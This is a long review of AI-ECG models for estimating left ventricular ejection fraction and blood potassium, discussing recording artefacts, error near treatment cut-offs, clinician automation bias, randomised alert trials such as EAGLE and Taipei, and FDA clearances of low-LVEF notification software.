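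Hamada and colleagues conclude from a study of 30 people that moving the chest electrodes affects the estimate. This is plausible, but with so few people the effect is hard to separate from ordinary variation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement with the first standard recording was 0.47 with the electrodes too high and 0.33 with them too low. But it was also only 0.47 when the standard recording was repeated about 15 minutes later, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. Deep breathing, clenched hands and electrical interference gave values between 0.51 and 0.59.

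Ordinary variation between recordings can also change the result. In another 149 patients with two recordings less than four minutes apart, the risk level changed in 51%, usually by one step. The program always gave the same answer when it analysed the same stored recording twice, so the differences came from the recordings. An output near a cut-off could easily fall on the other side in a recording made a few minutes later.

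Other tests simulate the problem. *LVCG* (2026) describes a network whose accuracy changed little with small simulated shifts in the electrodes but fell sharply with extreme ones. Its developers note that they still need to test it on real recordings made with misplaced electrodes. In *TRACE* (2026), researchers added noise, added a slow drift like that from breathing, or blanked two of the twelve leads. Among the models they had trained in the same way, only drift changed the ranking, so the best model on clean recordings isn't always the best on drifting ones.

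Both papers tested conventional ECG diagnoses. For potassium, the Stockholm team found that added noise increased the error. Misplaced electrodes may affect estimates of LVEF or blood values, but there is still little direct evidence of this.

### Fewer leads, wearables and photographs

The effect of using fewer leads is better studied. In the Tennessee adults, Karabayir and Akbilgic detected an LVEF below 40% with an AUROC of 0.92 using twelve leads and 0.90 using only lead I. They suggest that a single-lead model may transfer better between hospitals because it has fewer electrodes to misplace. But these recordings were also made in hospitals.

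Fewer studies have tested actual portable devices. Guo and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.89 for detecting an LVEF of 40% or below from smartwatch ECGs, and 0.87 for a model tested on single leads with added noise. Their own stethoscope had a lower AUROC of 0.85, but the studies involved different patients, so the difference can't be attributed to the device. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Improving Outcomes in Heart Disease*, a 2024 American Heart Association statement by Armoundas, Narayan and colleagues, recommends training models on ECGs recorded under the conditions in which doctors will use the models, because body position, lead placement and movement all affect the signal.

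Many clinics still print ECGs on paper, and photographing them with a phone would be the easiest way to get them into a model. *Digitizing paper ECGs at scale* tests software that converts images back into voltages, using paper ECGs from 266 patients in Norway. The recovered signals were shifted by an average of 0.9 milliseconds in scans and 1.9 milliseconds in iPhone photographs. These shifts are small compared with a QRS complex, which lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds, but some photographs had larger ones. A model also needs accurate wave heights.

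Other models analyse the image directly. *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* describes one that marks the parts of an ECG that influenced its diagnosis. On phone photographs from a clinic, many of the marks fell on the background. This suggests that shadows or creases could affect the output, although such marks do not always show what a network uses. Neither study measured how much less accurate an LVEF model is when it works from a photograph.

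### An estimate near a treatment cut-off

Suppose a model's LVEF estimates have a mean absolute error of 6 points, about the same as the personalised model of Thambiraj and colleagues. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is 6 ÷ 0.80, or 7.5 points. An estimate of 40% is 5 points, or 0.67 standard deviations, above the 35% cut-off for considering a defibrillator, so the chance that the patient's true value is 35% or below is about 25%.

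The table repeats the calculation for other estimates and errors. An error of 7.7 points is typical of models that use only the ECG, and an error of 4.1 points is typical of a good network that uses ultrasound images.

| Chance that LVEF is 35% or below | Error of 4.1 | Error of 6 | Error of 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 30% | 83% | 75% | 70% |
| Estimate 40% | 17% | 25% | 30% |
| Estimate 45% | 3% | 9% | 15% |
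| Estimate 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |

The "true value" here is the LVEF that an ultrasound would show, because the studies compare the AI's estimates with ultrasound measurements. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally large at every LVEF, and that patients with an estimate of 40% have true values that average 40%.

That last assumption can fail badly in a new clinic. Suppose instead that the errors average zero among patients with any given true value. The average true LVEF of patients with a particular estimate then depends on the group they come from:

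Average true LVEF = group mean + [true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)] × (estimate − group mean)

The same LVEF estimate can correspond to quite different true values in different groups of patients. In a group with a mean LVEF of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, patients with an estimate of 40% would have a true LVEF averaging 47%, and about 2% of them would be at 35% or below. In a heart failure clinic with a mean of 40% and the same spread, patients with that estimate would average 40%, and about 20% of them would be at 35% or below. These figures assume a bell curve, but real groups have more very low values than that, so 2% is probably too low.

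### A normal estimate that delays a test

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* reports a combined sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 79%. With that accuracy, a negative result lowers a 5% chance of a low LVEF to about 1%. For a breathless patient with a 40% chance, a negative result lowers it only to about 11%, which is far too high to justify cancelling an ultrasound. A negative NT-proBNP estimate can be even less reassuring. In the Oldenburg thesis, almost half of the negative results were wrong.

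Doctors may accept a wrong result even when they can check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

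The setting was artificial, with an unusually high error rate. In practice, though, a wrong ECG estimate could be harder to reject. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a cardiologist usually can't tell from an ECG whether an LVEF is 35% or 50%, so experience may offer less protection against a wrong estimate.

The simplest safeguard is for doctors to use the estimate to order extra tests, but never to skip one they already have a reason to order. If they follow that rule, a patient whose condition the model misses is no worse off than without the model. None of the studies of clinicians described here tested the rule, and a normal estimate might still make a doctor less likely to think of ordering a test.

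### A number that looks too precise

"LVEF 40%" looks the same on a screen whether it comes from an ultrasound or an ECG. An ECG estimate with a mean absolute error of 6 points would be more accurately shown as "25% to 55%", a range that includes both severe weakness and normal heart function. Showing the range makes it clear that the result can't settle a treatment decision, but the range has to be well calibrated, which the expected errors from the Stockholm potassium networks were not.

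Displaying an estimate's uncertainty may not be enough to stop it from misleading clinicians. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A message such as "arrange an ultrasound" may be safer than a number with a warning, because there is less to misread.

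Another safeguard is for the device to give no result when a recording is unreliable. Leaving out the least certain estimates reduced the average potassium error in Stockholm. The stethoscope also checks its recordings and gave no result for 9% of patients.

Guo and colleagues' counts imply that 15% of patients with a low LVEF (32 of 210) got no result, compared with 9% of the others (244 of 2,750). The published sensitivity of 77.5% excludes those 32 patients. If they count as missed, the device found 138 of the 210, or 66%. The paper doesn't report how accurate the estimates from rejected recordings would have been, so we can't tell how many mistakes the check prevented. A clinic that uses abstention needs to treat "no result" as a reason to repeat the ECG or order an ultrasound, because patients who get no result are more likely than average to have a weak heart.

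### An alarm with another cause

*Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* shows that the London patients wrongly flagged as having a low LVEF did have a higher risk of death, a question left open earlier. Among the 832 patients with an LVEF of 50% or above on ultrasound, 20.4% of those the model had flagged died over two years, compared with 9.6% of the others. After adjustment for age, known heart failure and other diseases, the flagged patients' risk of death was still about 1.6 times as high.

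These patients had something wrong, but drugs for a weak ventricle might not have been the right treatment. A flag could come from valve disease, a conduction fault, high potassium or a swapped electrode, each of which needs a different response. The paper also reports no significant difference in outcomes between true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which is hard to reconcile with its other results.

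*Black Box Warning* cites a study of ordinary ECG software in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm and prevent clots. These clinicians could have corrected the mistake by looking at the ECG, but clinicians can't check an LVEF or potassium estimate that way.

Requiring confirmation before treatment would prevent this kind of harm. After a low-LVEF flag, the doctor would check the ECG for a conduction fault or a misplaced lead, then order an ultrasound, which can also reveal valve disease. After a potassium alarm, the doctor would order a blood test and start emergency treatment before the result only if the patient's condition justifies it without the estimate. If the confirming test is normal, the doctor still has to look for another cause.

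Leaving confirmation to each doctor's judgement would be risky. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was correct. When it was wrong, they became 4.8 points less accurate, and students became 9.6 points less accurate. The feedback helped overall, but the least experienced readers were the most easily misled, and the least experienced staff are often the first to see a result on a hospital ward.

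### An estimate used to judge treatment

Comparing LVEF estimates from ECGs recorded before and after a few months of treatment may not show whether the heart has recovered. If each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 7.5 × √2, or 10.6 points. The estimate would then have to change by about 21 points before a doctor could be confident of a real change.

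If half of the error variance came from the patient's fixed personal offset, which cancels out, the necessary change would be about 15 points. But estimates tend to change less than the true value. If they changed half as much, a real improvement from 30% to 40% would raise the estimate by only 5 points on average, and the doctor could wrongly conclude that the treatment had failed. With potassium, an estimate that stays high after dialysis could lead to more treatment than the patient needs.

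Some treatments change the ECG directly. Patients with left bundle branch block and a weak heart may receive a special pacemaker that makes the walls of the ventricle contract together. In the study by Lee and colleagues, patients above the cut-off were 15 times as likely as the others to receive such a pacemaker or a defibrillator. Pacing changes the shape of the QRS complex, so a model's output could change even if the LVEF has not.

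Averaging several recordings would reduce the variation that Hamada and colleagues found between ECGs taken minutes apart, but it can't correct an estimate that responds too little or is affected by the pacemaker. To judge whether treatment has worked, the doctor needs the same reference test before and after treatment.

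## Randomised trials and regulatory clearance

An accurate alert helps a patient only if a doctor sees it, acts on it, and does something that ordinary care would not have done. Suppose a model correctly flags 40 of the 50 people with a low LVEF in a group of 1,000. If doctors order an ultrasound for half of those 40, they find 20 cases. If ordinary care would have found 15 of the 20 within a few months, the alerts have added only five diagnoses, and those five people benefit only if treatment helps them. Studies of stored ECGs can measure how many cases a model correctly flags, but not how often doctors act on the alerts or how many diagnoses the alerts add.

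A correct alert may not improve patients' outcomes. The NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* summarises an American randomised trial in 6,030 patients whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsened, started dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those receiving usual care.

### Low-ejection-fraction alerts in primary care

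*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports EAGLE, the largest trial of an alert for low LVEF. The researchers randomised 120 American primary care teams, from 45 clinics and hospitals, instead of individual patients. This limits the risk that a doctor who gets alerts for some patients may start to examine the others more closely.

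One group of 181 clinicians had access to the AI results, while another group of 177 practised as usual without them. Their patients were 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG in routine care. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, the network analysed every ECG in both groups. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose doctors knew about the flag with flagged patients whose doctors didn't.

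According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email suggesting an ultrasound after a positive result. They received further emails if they neither ordered one nor explained why not. Negative results went into the patient's record without an email.

The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an LVEF of 50% or below within 90 days.

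| | AI results shown | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Ultrasound, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Ultrasound, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% |

The alert therefore added about one diagnosis for every 200 ECGs. The odds ratio was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small. Among flagged patients, 14.5% were diagnosed within 90 days without the alert, so about three-quarters of the diagnoses made with it would probably have come in that time anyway.

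For every 100 flagged patients, the alert led to 11.5 more ultrasounds and 5 more diagnoses, or one extra diagnosis for every 2.3 extra ultrasounds.

Flagged patients made up 6% of the total, so their extra diagnoses account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage points gained overall. The rest came from patients the network had not flagged, whose doctors received no email about them. Rounding makes this split uncertain. The gain among unflagged patients could be due to chance, or the emails may have made clinicians think of heart failure more often in general.

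About half of the flagged patients had no ultrasound within 90 days, even with the reminders. If low LVEF was as common among them as among the flagged patients who were scanned (about 39%), doctors missed about as many cases as they found. The number of missed cases is probably lower, since doctors tend to scan the patients they are most worried about. COVID-19 may also have delayed some scans, since the last ECGs in the trial date from March 2020, when many hospitals were postponing routine scans.

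### The same kind of alert in hospital

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial in a Taipei hospital, with 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. The researchers randomised patients by medical record number, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups. The hospital's computer system displayed a warning only for flagged patients in the alert group.

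Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed an LVEF of 50% or below in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% interval 1.11 to 2.03). The surprising part is how they did it:

| Flagged patients | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 629 | 583 |
| Had an ultrasound | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| Low LVEF found | 79 | 50 |
| Scans that found low LVEF | 34% | 20% |

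With the alert, doctors found more cases with slightly fewer scans. Tsai and colleagues point to cardiology consultations as a possible explanation: 29.3% of flagged patients had one with the alert, compared with 23.5% without it. Cardiologists may be better at choosing whom to scan. This is plausible, but the team looked at consultations only after seeing the ultrasound results, so the explanation needs testing in another trial.

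The result is unlikely to be explained by people reading borderline ultrasounds differently because they knew about the alert. That would mostly add diagnoses just below the 50% cut-off, but the clearest increase was in patients with an LVEF of 31% to 40%, and there was no significant increase between 41% and 50%.

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the two trials with a smaller one in 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. New diagnoses were 36% more common with AI (95% interval 12% to 64%), and the number of ultrasounds hardly changed. The Nigerian trial adds little evidence on whether alerts are useful, because its protocol gave everyone in the AI group an ultrasound, which would reveal more low LVEF whether or not the AI worked.

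The combined analysis has other problems. Patients of the same team tend to receive similar care, so randomising teams provides less information than randomising the same 22,641 patients individually. Ahmed and colleagues corrected for this, but they treated EAGLE's 45 sites as the randomised units when the trial had randomised 120 teams. The same formula with 120 teams gives an effective sample of about 17,200 patients instead of 12,200, so their correction was probably too large. They also give EAGLE's positive predictive value as 19.5%, but that is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, and half of the flagged patients had no scan. They rate the certainty of the main result as high in the text but low in the table, because clinicians knew which group they were in and the trials differed in cut-off and follow-up.

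### Effects on deaths

Neither EAGLE nor the Taipei trial showed that patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. In Taipei, 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the control group died within 30 days. Bollmann and colleagues note that neither trial was designed to show such benefits.

A trial of this kind would have to be very large to detect a reduction in deaths. Suppose that treatment prevents one death during the trial for every 20 extra diagnoses, which is a generous assumption for a short follow-up. With one extra diagnosis per 200 ECGs, the alert would prevent one death per 4,000 ECGs. If 4.5% of patients died without the alert, the trial would need about 11 million patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Enrolling only flagged patients would reduce this number, but if 10% of them died without the alert, the trial would still need more than 200,000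 in each group. Researchers are more likely to get an answer by measuring outcomes that follow more directly from the diagnosis, such as starting heart failure drugs or being admitted to hospital with heart failure.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial that found fewer deaths when a network alerted doctors to hospital patients whose ECGs indicated a high risk of dying. The network does not estimate LVEF or a blood value. Among 15,965 patients of 39 physicians, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the reduction was in patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care when their doctors saw the alert.

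If the result is right, one patient in about 140 avoided death within 90 days, far more than a low-LVEF alert could achieve through extra diagnoses under the assumptions above. The trial didn't establish how the alert saved lives. One secondary result, a fall in cardiac deaths among high-risk patients from 2.4% to 0.2%, is hard to believe, although its confidence interval was very wide. The overall result only just reached significance, so another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect. Even so, the trial supports using ECG models as broad markers of risk, provided they are labelled that way.

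### The potassium alert

The main reason for a potassium alert is that it could arrive before the laboratory result. Lin and colleagues argue that a laboratory result takes more than half an hour and that some patients have a cardiac arrest while waiting. The same group tested an alert in a Taipei emergency department in 2022 and published the results in *Nature Communications* in January 2026.

The trial's registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2021), lists 14,989 participants. The trial excluded patients who had been treated for abnormal potassium before their ECG. When the network classed a patient in the alert group as high risk, a message in red letters appeared on the doctor's screen, even if the doctor was working on another patient's record. The two main outcomes were treatment for high potassium and treatment for low potassium within three hours.

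Before the trial, the doctors agreed on cut-offs at which at least 40% of alerts should be correct, so that they wouldn't start ignoring the message because of frequent false alarms. In the group's earlier study, which used a lower threshold, only 10% to 15% of alarms for high potassium were correct. The higher cut-offs reduced false alarms but also lowered sensitivity. According to Kaur and colleagues, the alert detected 52.2% of patients with high potassium and 34.7% of those with low potassium, with a specificity of about 99%.

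The alert did not significantly increase the overall treatment rate, which was 8.0% with the alert and 7.7% without it. But among patients whom the network had correctly flagged as having high potassium, the rate rose from 41.6% to 69.1%.

These two results may be consistent, because most patients in an emergency department have normal potassium and the alert can't help them. If about 2% of the patients had high potassium, as in the group's earlier study, the network would have correctly flagged roughly 80 patients in each half of the trial. Raising the treatment rate among those 80 by 27.5 percentage points would mean treating about 22 more people out of about 7,500. That would raise the overall rate by only 0.3 points, which is the difference the trial found.

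The subgroup result is still weaker evidence than the overall comparison. The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely one is to show a large difference by chance. With only about 80 patients in each arm of the subgroup, a few unusual cases also affect the result more.

Looking only at patients whom the network flagged correctly has further problems. Doctors don't know at the time which alerts are correct. The subgroup also leaves out people with false alarms, who may have received potassium-lowering drugs they didn't need, and people whose high potassium the network missed. The overall comparison includes these people, so it counts harms as well as benefits. Identifying the correctly flagged patients also requires a blood result. If alerts prompted doctors to order blood tests for some patients who would otherwise have had none, the correctly flagged patients in the two groups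 would no longer be comparable.

The choice of outcome may have hidden some of the effect. The registry's list of treatments for high potassium includes loop diuretics, which doctors also give for fluid overload, and β2-agonists, which they also give for asthma. Patients who received these drugs for other reasons would count as treated in both groups. Three hours is also long enough for the laboratory result to reach a doctor who had no alert, so the trial could miss treatment that started half an hour sooner. Even so, doctors in the control group treated only 41.6% of the correctly flagged patients within three hours, so the alert may have worked partly by drawing attention to a result that the doctor would have received anyway.

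The secondary outcomes listed in the registry include cardiac arrest within three days and death within a year. These matter more than how soon patients received insulin, because faster treatment is worthwhile only if patients do better.

The absence of an alert does almost nothing to rule out a potassium problem. The table uses the published sensitivities and a specificity of 99%. The kidney patient's 20% risk is hypothetical.

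| | Chance before the ECG | Chance if no alert appears |
|---|---|---|
| High potassium, typical emergency patient | 2% | 1% |
| High potassium, patient with failing kidneys | 20% | 11% |
| Low potassium, typical emergency patient | 20% | 14% |

A busy doctor who has learned that the red message is usually worth attention could easily take its absence to mean that potassium is normal. The doctor would then put off the kidney patient's blood test even though the chance of high potassium is still about one in nine. The system's designers could reduce this risk by stating on the screen that potassium may be high even when no message appears.

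### Trials still under way

A potassium alert is better suited to people with kidney disease, because high potassium is more common among them and they are mostly at home, away from a laboratory. Peking University First Hospital is leading a study of a portable AI-ECG device for outpatients with moderate to severe chronic kidney disease. The study is due to enrol 1,066 people at three Chinese hospitals and finish at the end of December 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Monitoring Hyperkalemia Using Point-of-care AI-enabled ECG Device*. It excludes people who are on dialysis or expect to start within six months.

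To show that the device helps, a trial would need to find benefits such as fewer emergency admissions and fewer dangerous heart rhythms, not just more cases of high potassium. Several drugs that protect the heart also raise potassium. Monitoring could benefit patients by allowing more of them to keep taking these drugs safely, but false alarms could lead doctors to stop the drugs. Any trial should therefore count unnecessary blood tests and medication changes alongside the benefits.

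Mayo Clinic's *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Detection of Hospitalized Dyskalemia* describes a study of using AI-ECG to monitor hospital patients for high and low potassium. The study has stopped enrolling patients but lists no publications. The useful outcomes would be time to a confirmed result, correct treatment, cardiac arrest and death. The researchers would also need to report how often treatment pushed potassium too far the other way.

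Syfrah also lists an observational study of whether patients with confirmed high potassium survive longer when doctors treat them sooner, and whether an AI-ECG score identifies those who benefit most. The researchers will apply statistical methods to existing hospital records to imitate a randomised trial. This is difficult because doctors usually treat the sickest patients first, which can make early treatment look harmful.

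Two more randomised trials of low-LVEF screening, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had not reported results when Ahmed and colleagues updated their search in September 2026. A cost-effectiveness study used a mathematical model to extend EAGLE's 90-day results over patients' lifetimes. These projections are useful for planning, but they depend on the assumption that earlier diagnosis improves survival, which EAGLE did not test.

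### What regulators have cleared

The products with American clearances described here each give a yes-or-no answer about one condition. None is cleared to report a blood value or a numerical LVEF from an ECG.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places these products in a category for software that suggests the likelihood of a heart condition so that doctors can arrange further tests. According to Innolitics' *Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*, the category's definition excludes "diagnostic quality output". Software that displayed "LVEF 38%" as a measurement would therefore not fit the category.

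| Product | Cleared | Target | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anumana low-LVEF algorithm | September 2023, updated July 2025 | LVEF 40% or below | Adults at risk of heart failure |
| Tempus ECG-Low EF | July 2025 | LVEF 40% or below | Aged 40 or over, at risk of heart failure |
| Tempus ECG-PH | August 2026 | Average pressure in the lung arteries above 20 mmHg | Aged 40 or over, with symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of high lung-artery pressure |

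*FDA Product Code QYE* lists five clearances for low-LVEF software and names Eko Health among the manufacturers. RegDataLab's *QYE — Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* also lists a Bunkerhill Health product cleared in September 2025. Innolitics' *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction Screening Tool* describes an earlier FDA category for a low-LVEF screening tool that could be used only during a declared public health emergency.

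According to the FDA's clearance summary (2025), Anumana's device can return only "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" or "Error". Doctors should not use it to monitor patients or to analyse ECGs in which a pacemaker drives the heartbeat. A positive result "may suggest the need for further clinical evaluation", and a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient.

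The Tempus label is stricter. The FDA (2025) summary warns doctors not to start treatment for low LVEF based on the result, not to rule out low LVEF because of a negative result, and not to repeat the test in the same patient within 12 months. The software calculates a risk score but shows the doctor only "detected" or "not detected". This is sensible because the score is uncalibrated and a doctor might mistake it for a probability.

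Both labels leave it to the doctor to confirm a positive result. The Tempus summary gives an ultrasound as a typical next step, but neither label requires one. In the EAGLE trial, which also left this decision to doctors, half of the flagged patients had no scan.

The labels also limit how far a hospital can use a negative result to avoid scans. Bollmann and colleagues suggest that a negative result could help doctors give some low-risk emergency patients a lower priority for ultrasound, as long as symptoms and other tests agree. This is compatible with the labels if the patient still gets a scan when the doctor has reason to order one, but cancelling the scan because of the ECG result alone would not be.

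Anumana's label lists women who have recently given birth as an at-risk group. Most of them are under 40, and the original FDA summary (2023) reports lower sensitivity in younger patients. The device could therefore miss a larger share of cases in this group than its overall sensitivity suggests. Tempus avoids this problem by excluding everyone under 40, so its product can't be used for most of these women.

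Under the route these companies used, a manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so clearance doesn't mean that the device improves patients' health. The FDA compared Anumana's first device with Viz HCM, software that looks for abnormally thick heart muscle, and later compared the Tempus device with Anumana's. The clinical evidence in both low-LVEF summaries comes from stored records rather than from a trial showing that patients did better. On those records, each device had to exceed preset targets for sensitivity and specificity.

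A device can also change after clearance. The FDA has approved a plan under which Anumana may update its algorithm without a new application. Anumana must test each update on a dataset with at least 20% new data, and neither sensitivity nor specificity may fall below the previous version's. At least one of them must improve, but raising the lower limit of the confidence interval counts as an improvement. Adding patients to a test usually narrows the interval, so an update could pass without being more accurate. Hospitals should check which version they have before relying on published results.

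The FDA (2026) cleared the newest product, Tempus ECG-PH, to detect signs of a lung-artery pressure above 20 mmHg. Among patients whose pressure was measured directly, the main sensitivity figure of 87.9% comes from those at 25 mmHg or above, and the specificity of 71.5% from those at 20 or below. Both figures exclude patients just above the cut-off, who are probably the hardest to classify. At the 5.6% prevalence that the company assumed, only 15.5% of positive results would be correct. Under the product's label, doctors should therefore not order invasive tests, such as passing a catheter into the heart, based on this result alone.

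Companies are already promoting ECG products for potassium. AccurKardia's AK+ Guard analyses lead I to alert people to high potassium outside the clinic, and HospiMedica's *Single Lead AI ECG Tool Detects Moderate to Severe Hyperkalemia Outside Clinic* reports that the product won an industry award. That award doesn't amount to regulatory clearance, and the clearances for low LVEF don't cover potassium. Regulators outside the United States make their own decisions, so hospitals elsewhere need to check the local approval and its exact wording.
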